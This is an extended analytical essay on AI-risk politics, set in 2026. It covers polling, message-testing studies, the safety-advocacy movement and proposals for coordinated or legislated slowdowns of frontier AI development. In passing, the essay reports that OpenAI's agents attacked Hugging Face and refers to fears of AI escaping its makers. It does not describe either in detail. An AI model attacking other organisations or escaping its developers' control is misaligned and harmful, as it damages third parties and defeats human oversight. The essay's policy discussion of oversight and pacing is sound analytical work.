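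Campaigners against data centres mostly talk about electricity bills, pollution and who gets to decide. Voters raised utility bills and data centres "almost every time" Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, knocked on doors, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Memphis, Black-led groups that fought the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site saw their fight as part of a much older struggle over where industry puts its waste. Candidates noticed these concerns, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after an advertisement called his opponent "the face of data centers", as FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reported. Ohioans had many other reasons to choose between the two, though.

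Other campaigns began with concerns about children or work. Parents have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in the companies' chatbots. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit how studios could use AI.

Polls show little sign that these concrete complaints have pushed out the more abstract fear of losing control of AI. In an Associated Press-NORC survey reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*.

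Politicians combine the concerns too. In the autumn of 2025 Josh Hawley, a populist Republican senator, co-sponsored separate bills to keep AI companions away from minors, to make companies report layoffs caused by AI, and to test advanced systems for loss of control. Sanders, on the left, and Trump's ally Steve Bannon, on the right, have called for federal action. These newcomers to the debate seem to have brought the older concern about loss of control to people whom safety researchers rarely reached.

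They have also changed it. In a victory speech, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff said that "tech titans build bunkers while warning" that their own creation could cause human extinction. Researchers who wrote about extinction usually blamed a hard technical problem made worse by competition, whereas Ossoff blamed rich men. His version makes it hard to argue that a careful company deserves to win.

Some safety advocates feared a broad movement against AI. The writer Anton Leicht predicted that a mass movement would fall for simple slogans and muddle the policy debate. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, thought an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would put badly informed people in charge, and cited the dispute over data centres' water use. Their concern is justified when it comes to remedies. A town that limits data centres may slow the growth of computing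 power a little, but a company can build elsewhere, and the limit doesn't show whether the company's models are safe. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab thinks experts like these underestimate the public. She believes a movement can hold many factions together if they share one goal, as climate campaigners did, but she wondered whether people worried about AI could agree on one.

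### How people received the call to slow down

Amodei's September essay, which Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported, is a useful test of whether building frontier models gives a company the authority to define safety. Safety-focused developers had never been more outspoken or in a stronger position, so if it does, the public should have believed what they said they were doing.

Nobody appears to have counted how the press treated the essay. Ten of the articles published between September and December show a range of reactions, but they are far too few to show how common each one was. Four treated the call mainly as a matter of safety. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, asked whether the companies had "finally come to their senses", and news reports about two polls described the leaders as asking for a slowdown and more oversight. Alberto, in *The AI Industry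 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, knew that some readers considered the essay marketing for Anthropic's share sale, but took Amodei at his word.

Three writers saw both a real danger and a self-interested company. Karpf agreed that commercial pressure makes the danger worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and had not been worried enough to delay its share sale. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* welcomed the appeal but suspected that the industry wanted to get ahead of government rules. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* accepted that there were good reasons for alarm, but complained that no company had named a model it would delay as a result. It also warned that talk of superintelligence makes it easier to overlook the harm AI already does. Vance, quoted in the headline, thought the companies'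 request for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

The remaining three focused mainly on money. Albergotti (2026) stated his view in his title, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, and The American Conservative saw a cartel. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, appeared the day after Amodei announced the six-week training delay. TechRadar had noted the lack of such a delay in September, but Hot Air still repeated a joke that Amodei's essay should have been called "We Must Regulate My Competition". The post also claimed that Anthropic and its circle control the institutions that would oversee AI. It showed personal and financial ties, which justify scrutiny but do not establish control.

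News reporters mostly reported the warning, while commentators asked who would gain. That difference may reflect their jobs more than anything about AI. Governments were the most suspicious. Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

The public was more receptive to a slowdown than to the AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about the calls for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. But 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The poll does not show whether the essay persuaded anyone, since many people may have agreed already.

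People who build AI clearly get a hearing. To illustrate the fear of extinction, the same article mentioned two people, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over that fear and Evan Hubinger, who still works there. But Amodei's position, which brings him attention, also gives people a reason to doubt him. A professor who made the same proposal would probably have had a smaller audience, but nobody would have asked about his financial interest.

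### Was silence the cause?

Safety advocates spoke publicly before officials stopped using their language. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio published a long international report on AI safety. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity as soon as it ended.

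The dates fit other causes better. Trump took office in January 2025 promising to undo his predecessor's AI rules. That month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that convinced many in Washington that America's lead was in danger. Investors were also investing heavily in AI, and governments wanted a share of the money. More speeches about catastrophe would hardly have outweighed these pressures.

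Silence explains more if it means not speaking to ordinary people. The safety movement preferred what Transformer called an "inside game", and put its people in AI companies, think tanks and government offices. This approach won it President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump cancelled on his first day back in office. Few voters knew enough about the order to care that it was gone. The proposed ban on state AI laws failed partly because parents, musicians and conservative activists had their own reasons to oppose it. With more public support, the safety movement might have kept more of its gains. But that support may not have been available in early 2025, because most people had not yet seen AI go badly wrong.

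The dangers of AI returned to politics in 2026 in large part because OpenAI's agents attacked another company, a worried researcher publicly left Anthropic, and many Americans blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Earlier warnings probably helped people make sense of the attack, because the idea of an AI escaping its makers was already familiar.

Safety-focused developers have had less success persuading people that they are more careful than their rivals. They have made that case constantly, so silence can't explain this. Each time a company warns that its product could be catastrophic and then releases a stronger version, it gives politicians like Ossoff another contradiction to point out in speeches.

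## Would safety advocates keep the story by speaking sooner or louder?

Safety advocates warned about advanced AI years before most politicians took an interest, but governments still stopped using the advocates' terms. Whether an earlier start or a bigger campaign would have helped depends partly on how people form opinions, which political scientists have studied with issues much older than AI.

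### Does the first message stick?

Early experiments on framing mostly showed people one side's view of an issue, or nothing at all. The study notes *Chong and Druckman framing public opinion in competitive democracies* explain that this exaggerates the power of framing in a real debate, where people hear from both sides. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran a more realistic test, giving adults and students different mixtures of arguments about a plan to manage urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally.

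The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people read it. When both sides had a strong argument, such as free speech against public safety, their effects tended to cancel out. Repeating a weak argument, such as that a rally would disrupt traffic, did little to strengthen it.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) spread the arguments out over time to test whether going first helps. In one experiment, 1,302 people gave their views on the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001, over ten days. In the other, 749 people considered urban growth over 21 days, according to The Journalist's Resource. Opposing arguments again cancelled out when people read them together. But when days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the last one they read, because the earlier one's effect had faded.

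The exception was people who weighed each argument as they read it. They formed more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read first. If the same is true of opinions about AI, an early warning could have a lasting effect on the few who follow the subject closely, such as legislative staff and specialist reporters, while most voters remain open to whoever speaks last.

The experiments are only a rough guide to AI. They lasted weeks, the researchers made sure everyone read the arguments, and nothing happened in the meantime to prove either side right. Safety advocates also weren't really the first to reach the public, since *The Terminator* came out in 1984.

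A political party can remain the more trusted one on an issue for decades, but not by speaking first. American voters have long tended to trust Republicans more on crime and defence, and Democrats more on health care and schools. In 1996 the political scientist John Petrocik called this issue ownership and traced it to a party's record and the groups it represents. A party gains when a campaign focuses on an issue it owns, so it tries to make voters think about that issue.

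Later researchers distinguished the party people first associate with an issue from the party they trust to handle it. Among people who follow AI, Anthropic may be the company first associated with safety. Trust is harder to earn, because a company cannot easily show voters a catastrophe it prevented. Neither American party clearly owns the issue, since Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley both campaign on it. That leaves an opening for safety advocates, but also for populists and industry groups.

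### Testing messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that advocates have been using the wrong message. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to get the public involved in AI policy. According to the paper, talk of extinction fails to move people because they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and take little interest in dangers that have no connection to their own lives.

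In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

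This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. It also measures what people say they find compelling, which may differ from what they would act on. The team set demographic quotas and weighted the answers, but it recruited people through online panels, not by random sampling. It also tested only three messages per theme, so a single unpopular one, about an AI therapist, pulled down the average for mental health.

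Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Because these messages also warn of catastrophe, the results are stronger evidence against talking about extinction than against talking about large-scale danger. The jobs theme may be weaker than its score suggests, because people in focus groups cared about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

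A British trial by the research group Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action. The group's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted for about 1,600 participants, but the trial, completed in March 2026, had 3,467. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Since the top score is exactly 100, these are probably scores relative to the highest, not percentages of readers willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

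The two tests had similar results for extinction but not for jobs. Messages about jobs came first in America, while in Britain they came well behind messages about the environment, which came first. The American test had no environmental messages, so we can't tell whether they would have beaten jobs there too. The countries may differ, or people may find a message about jobs compelling without wanting to do anything about it. Which explanation is right matters for any campaign about unemployment.

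Neither result shows that warnings of extinction do harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Advocates can therefore talk about both, although readers who become concerned may still not act.

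Both message tests took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots. They conclude that people respond to vivid examples. If so, the attack should have made warnings about loss of control more persuasive, and repeating the tests would show whether it did.

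### Did fear of losing control halve?

Some campaigners cite a Seismic Foundation figure that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Warnings about extinction became more common in that time, so the fall would suggest that speaking louder had failed or even backfired.

The figure is doubtful. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced the survey's results, doesn't mention such a fall. The foundation interviewed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. One round of interviews can't measure a change over two years, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll, perhaps with a different question. In November, Trippenbach and Scala cited the same survey as evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. Both claims could be true only if they refer to different questions.

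Differences in wording can easily produce a gap that large. The table compares an earlier AP-NORC poll with Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI* (a 2023 British government survey), and Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024).

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, US | Concern about "loss of human oversight in AI use" | 85% at least somewhat concerned |
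| AP-NORC, US | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| CDEI, UK | The greatest risks AI poses to society | 34% chose "Humans will lose control of AI" |
| Rethink Priorities, UK | The three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without prompting | About 9% named AI |

The same survey question can produce very different figures depending on which answers are counted. Verasight's broad measure put concern at 85%, but the figure is 58% if we count only respondents who were very or extremely concerned, and 31% if we count only those who were extremely concerned. Comparing the broad measure from one year with a narrow one from another would show a large drop in concern even if opinion hadn't changed.

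Polls that repeat a question are better evidence of a trend. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, up from 37% in 2021. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of addresses. In Britain, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, from King's College London, reported that the share who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked the British public about six uses of AI in two surveys, and DIGIT reported that concern rose for all six.

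Other polls give a more mixed picture. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found 36% of Americans positive about AI and 33% concerned, both up from the year before. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reported that the survey involved 2,036 interviews and that concern had risen three points. *UK Compass* (June 2026) found 69% of British adults concerned about the future of AI and only 19% excited. Fathom's respondents may have sounded calmer because they were American or because they were asked a different question.

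These trends concern AI in general, not loss of control, but they give no reason to believe that fear has halved. Advocates can't claim much credit for them either, because the increases are modest and have many possible causes. Most people already say they are worried, but when the Seismic Foundation asked people to rank problems, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, and politicians can safely neglect a worry that few voters put first.

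### Should advocates build a movement?

One answer is to turn that worry into organised pressure. *Effective AI Outreach* uses the campaigns against nuclear weapons as its model, which it credits with helping to bring about the 1963 test ban treaty and the 1987 missile treaty. Governments had other reasons to sign, including fear after the Cuban missile crisis and a new Soviet leader who wanted to cut arms spending. Still, the protests made it harder for politicians to ignore nuclear weapons.

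Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) argues that a popular campaign for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. Experts still don't know which policies will make AI safe. A movement formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on computing power for training, would already have an unworkable demand. Experts can change their minds quickly, but a popular movement tends to treat a change of demand as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can point to the number of deaths when they want to move from seat belts to speed limits, but AI safety campaigners have no similar evidence because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has gone down.

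Leicht therefore expected a movement to drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of big technology companies. He also feared that donors would undermine existing support. Senators had rejected the ban on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was genuine, and they might have dismissed it if a wealthy foundation had organised it. He also thought the public would blame respectable policy groups for the conduct of protesters. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only if people can tell the two apart.

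He preferred small groups that speak for particular people on particular issues. His example was Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, argued that safety advocates should give up some control of their story to gain allies. It said that they had left a gap for lobbyists, populists and violent individuals to fill by keeping to conversations among experts. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would act on AI regardless, and that whichever organised groups turned up would shape the law. He thought that worries about jobs, surveillance and superintelligence all come from a few rich people controlling a powerful technology without answering to anyone.

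John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wanted advocates to approach parents and people who oppose data centres. His main concern is extinction, but he thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". His career also illustrates Leicht's worry about association. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he talked about burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

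#### What happened in 2026

Leicht was right that popular causes would crowd out the original concern with safety. But the campaigns against data centres grew mostly without help from safety advocates, so advocates could not have prevented the crowding out by declining to build a movement. His argument shows why they may be unable to steer populist anger about AI, but it is less convincing as a reason to stay away from a movement that already exists.

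Critics attacked the safety movement's donors in 2026, as he had predicted, but they focused mostly on Anthropic's money and its ties to evaluators. Those would have drawn attention even without protests.

The worst case of the kind he feared came in April, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public PauseAI chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. The attack doesn't seem to have stopped legislators from acting, since Illinois passed its law on independent audits in July.

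Evidence from climate protests also suggests that an unpopular movement can still help its cause. In a randomised trial, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* compared people who had read an article about disruptive protests with people who had not. The readers were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem, and slightly more likely to support three environmental policies. But they were less likely to call themselves environmentalists, and no more willing to act. The comparison with AI is limited, because reading about soup thrown on a painting is very different from reading about a firebomb.

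Some evidence also supports alliances. About 300 people marched through London in February 2026, in what *One year of PauseAI UK* called the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. Half came from PauseAI and half from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, so the alliance roughly doubled the crowd. But at about the same time, a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures, and the residents stopped the project. Signing is easier than marching, though the residents also had a specific project to oppose.

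Drawing more people into the debate doesn't guarantee action on the danger that safety advocates care about most. At the last G7 summit, leaders prioritised protecting children from AI, and the ministers' declaration left out loss of control, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The declaration did cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Leicht and McCoy could both cite this as evidence for their views, Leicht because a more popular cause took priority, and McCoy because an organised constituency got results.

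### Talking to the people who write the rules

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that the main shortage is direct work with policymakers. Its author, who runs a think tank that does such work and admits the conflict of interest, estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Industry has had much more access to policymakers. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

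The post also accuses advocates of censoring themselves. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, sent a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any risks, because they feared that officials who disagreed with one would stop reading. The author's group refused to sign and sent its own. Among 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation, 518 mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". Counting words is a crude test, since a writer can discuss loss of control without using either of the last two terms, but their low counts suggest that few submissions discussed it.

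The groups that made the joint submission were already taking part in the conversation and chose milder language, which differs from the silence Anthropic's defenders have in mind.

The post recommends repetition, because a single meeting rarely changes a busy official's mind. Chong and Druckman's finding that the effects of messages fade supports this, but they also found that repeating a weak argument does little. Advocates therefore need to know whether officials have forgotten the argument or never found it persuasive. The post concedes that some officials heard the argument and dismissed it.

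Between December 2024 and spring 2026, about three full-time advisers at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded 125 British politicians from several parties to sign a statement that recognised the risk of extinction and called for binding rules. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* also credits them with two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment in the Commons, and recommends more funding. The signatures suggest that politicians are willing to talk about extinction. But politicians risk little by signing a statement, and the government's promised AI bill has stalled.

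American politicians have also become more willing to discuss the subject. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had spoken publicly about loss of control or artificial general intelligence, up from a handful in early 2023, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The post says the number doubles roughly every 5.5 months, but if the handful was five members, it doubled only about every 14 months. The post counts about three members who push for safety even when doing so puts them at some disadvantage.

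### Losing the words or losing the remedy

Advocates who keep to private meetings leave other people to explain AI to the public. They can also lose control of the story by joining a broad movement, because their allies will have a say in what it demands.

For policy, losing safety advocates' language matters less than losing their proposed remedies. California's law covers catastrophic risk whatever Washington calls the technology, and a senator's vote for audits counts the same if he casts it because he distrusts billionaires. But if a movement that began with concern about runaway AI won only a limit on data centres, it would have kept the public's attention without getting anyone to test a model.

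When legislators ignore a subject, even a muddled movement may be better than none, because it gives them a reason to act. By late 2026 they were no longer ignoring AI, and the contents of bills mattered more. That strengthens the case for direct work with policymakers and for the narrow groups Leicht favours. Public support is still necessary, because a rule that few voters care about is easy to repeal.

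Some campaigners hope that a narrow cause will lead to broader rules. In Britain, the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm on social media, helped build support for the Online Safety Act of 2023, which covers far more than self-harm. AI laws have not clearly followed that path. In 2025 California passed one law on companion chatbots, after teenagers' deaths, and a separate one on frontier models that grew out of a bill from the year before. Fear for children may have made legislators more willing to regulate AI in general, but the rules on catastrophic risk came from people who had specifically asked for them.

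## Can developers slow down together?

In the argument for staying in the race, a cautious developer either keeps going or stops alone while its rivals carry on. Most proposals that AI companies and their critics made in 2026 fall between these two options. A company can promise to slow down if its rivals meet certain conditions, several companies can agree on limits, a government can impose limits on all of them, or governments can make a deal with each other. The more developers an arrangement covers, the less a careless rival can gain from it, but the harder it is to agree on.

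### Anthropic's conditional promises

A company can make a conditional promise without anyone else's consent. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it added an appendix to its Responsible Scaling Policy with promises that depend on how advanced and how careful its competitors are.

| Situation | What Anthropic must conclude | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
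| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay development and release until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and would cost it no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

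A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that the overall pace must have risen, so the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster but something else slowed it down by as much.

That threshold may be close, since METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic's own test is stricter because it measures progress in capabilities generally, against the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much.

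Anthropic decides whether any of these situations has arisen. It admits it will often have to use its best judgement because it will lack the information to be sure. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and the board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

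Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers the case it fears most, being level with a careless rival, because it would have no lead and not all its competitors would be careful. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the writer recalls dismissing an earlier Anthropic pledge, which also depended on every rival, as one the company would never have to keep. Anthropic can reply that pausing alone would achieve least in this case, and that it would still strongly consider doing so.

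The appendix does answer the claim that a developer loses ground by holding back, because Anthropic would stop only while it could do so without falling behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows the size of its lead behaves in much the same way. But the appendix doesn't stop other developers from going ahead. Anthropic does not appear to have invoked any of these clauses by December 2026, and it presented its six-week training delay as a separate, voluntary step.

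### Proposals for a joint slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a way to pause AI by worldwide agreement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A few days later OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

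Their employees followed in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research, said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. More than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies eventually signed it, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

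The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thought this made the statement easier to sign, since people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it was time for one. The signatories' comments support this view. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

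Karnofsky doubts that every AI company prefers mutual restraint. The letter is some evidence that they do, though employees can want a slowdown that their employer does not. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not responded when Gold (2026) wrote *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Each company would let in embedded evaluators, partly so that others could check any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The steps could overlap, and he expected some to be much harder than others.

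Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because models then were too weak to provide evidence of how later ones might go wrong. He considers current models a rich source of such evidence. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment.

Altman agreed with the general aim but did not want companies to wait for new laws or legal exemptions. He said OpenAI now prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model much more capable (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

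On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed two principles for shared standards. One would limit how much smarter than people AI may become, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. The other would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

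OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Companies could measure perplexity cheaply and often, but they would have to use the same secret text and correct for differences in how their models divide it up. The measure could also miss some dangers, because training a model to act as an agent can make it better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would also use other tests, and it has promised to publish its own progress on perplexity.

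### What competition law allows

Altman said in July that the hard part was finding a way to slow down that did not look like collusion or let the biggest developers shut out competitors, Inc. Russia reported. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies from the law firm Holland & Knight, a court could treat an agreement to pace AI as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The law that protects some joint research would only partly cover such an agreement.

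A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would be dangerous, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe.

Officials have mostly said companies can cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any company with a specific concern. He also cited a 2014 government statement that allows companies to share technical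 information about cyber threats. But that statement does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

Companies can probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but agreeing on when to train the next model is much riskier. This may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree in September about whether they needed a waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Those talks seem to have been about safety in general. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain conversations, and OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown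 would be legal, according to a Wired report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from American AI companies. By September it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. It would help companies exchange warnings, but as described it would not let them agree to slow down. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would allow such an agreement.

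Companies can still slow down separately. Anthropic can announce a waiting period and OpenAI can decide to copy it, as long as they do not agree on it beforehand. This is legally safer than an agreement, but neither company can rely on the other to continue.

Biologists once voluntarily paused some of their research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, and the US government issued formal guidelines the following year. But the field was small, public money paid for most of it, and nobody yet had a product to sell. The pause also lasted only months, and its organisers were clear about what they needed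 to decide before it ended.

If AI companies agreed to slow down together, each would lose less to the others by holding back, but the agreement would not stop a company that refused to join. By December 2026 the leading developers had held talks and published proposals but had apparently not agreed to slow down. They had also kept releasing advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

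### Amodei's five principles for a law

A law can bind companies that would never accept limits voluntarily. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for such a law. The table shows what each principle would require, based mostly on the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), alongside the closest thing Anthropic was already doing.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's voluntary version |
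|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains, uses internally or releases a new frontier model, and public reports of serious incidents | Regular Risk Reports |
| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block training, internal use or release | Outside evaluators without that power |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's | METR, since October |
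| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones, which an agency could extend | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Safety that keeps pace with capability | Power to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security | Pretraining delayed until at least January |

The law would cover companies at or near the frontier. Federal rules would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that obeyed them could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

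#### How a waiting period would work

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. Companies already use models this way to some extent. Amodei worries about a later stage, when models build their successors without people understanding or directing the work. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it keeps the process from speeding out of control and gives people time to study each new model.

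Suppose a company takes 180 days to get from one frontier model to the next. If a rule barred it from using each new model to develop the next one for the first 75 days, the cycle could stretch to 255 days, slowing progress by up to 29%. If AI later cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait could stretch it to 105 days and slow progress by up to 71%. A 14-day wait would slow the longer cycle by at most 7% and the shorter one by at most 32%. The real effects would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. An advantage of the rule is that it slows progress more when AI is improving itself faster.

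Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated the delay with a more detailed model. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He made the generous assumption that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company always followed the rule. These figures are medians from very wide ranges.

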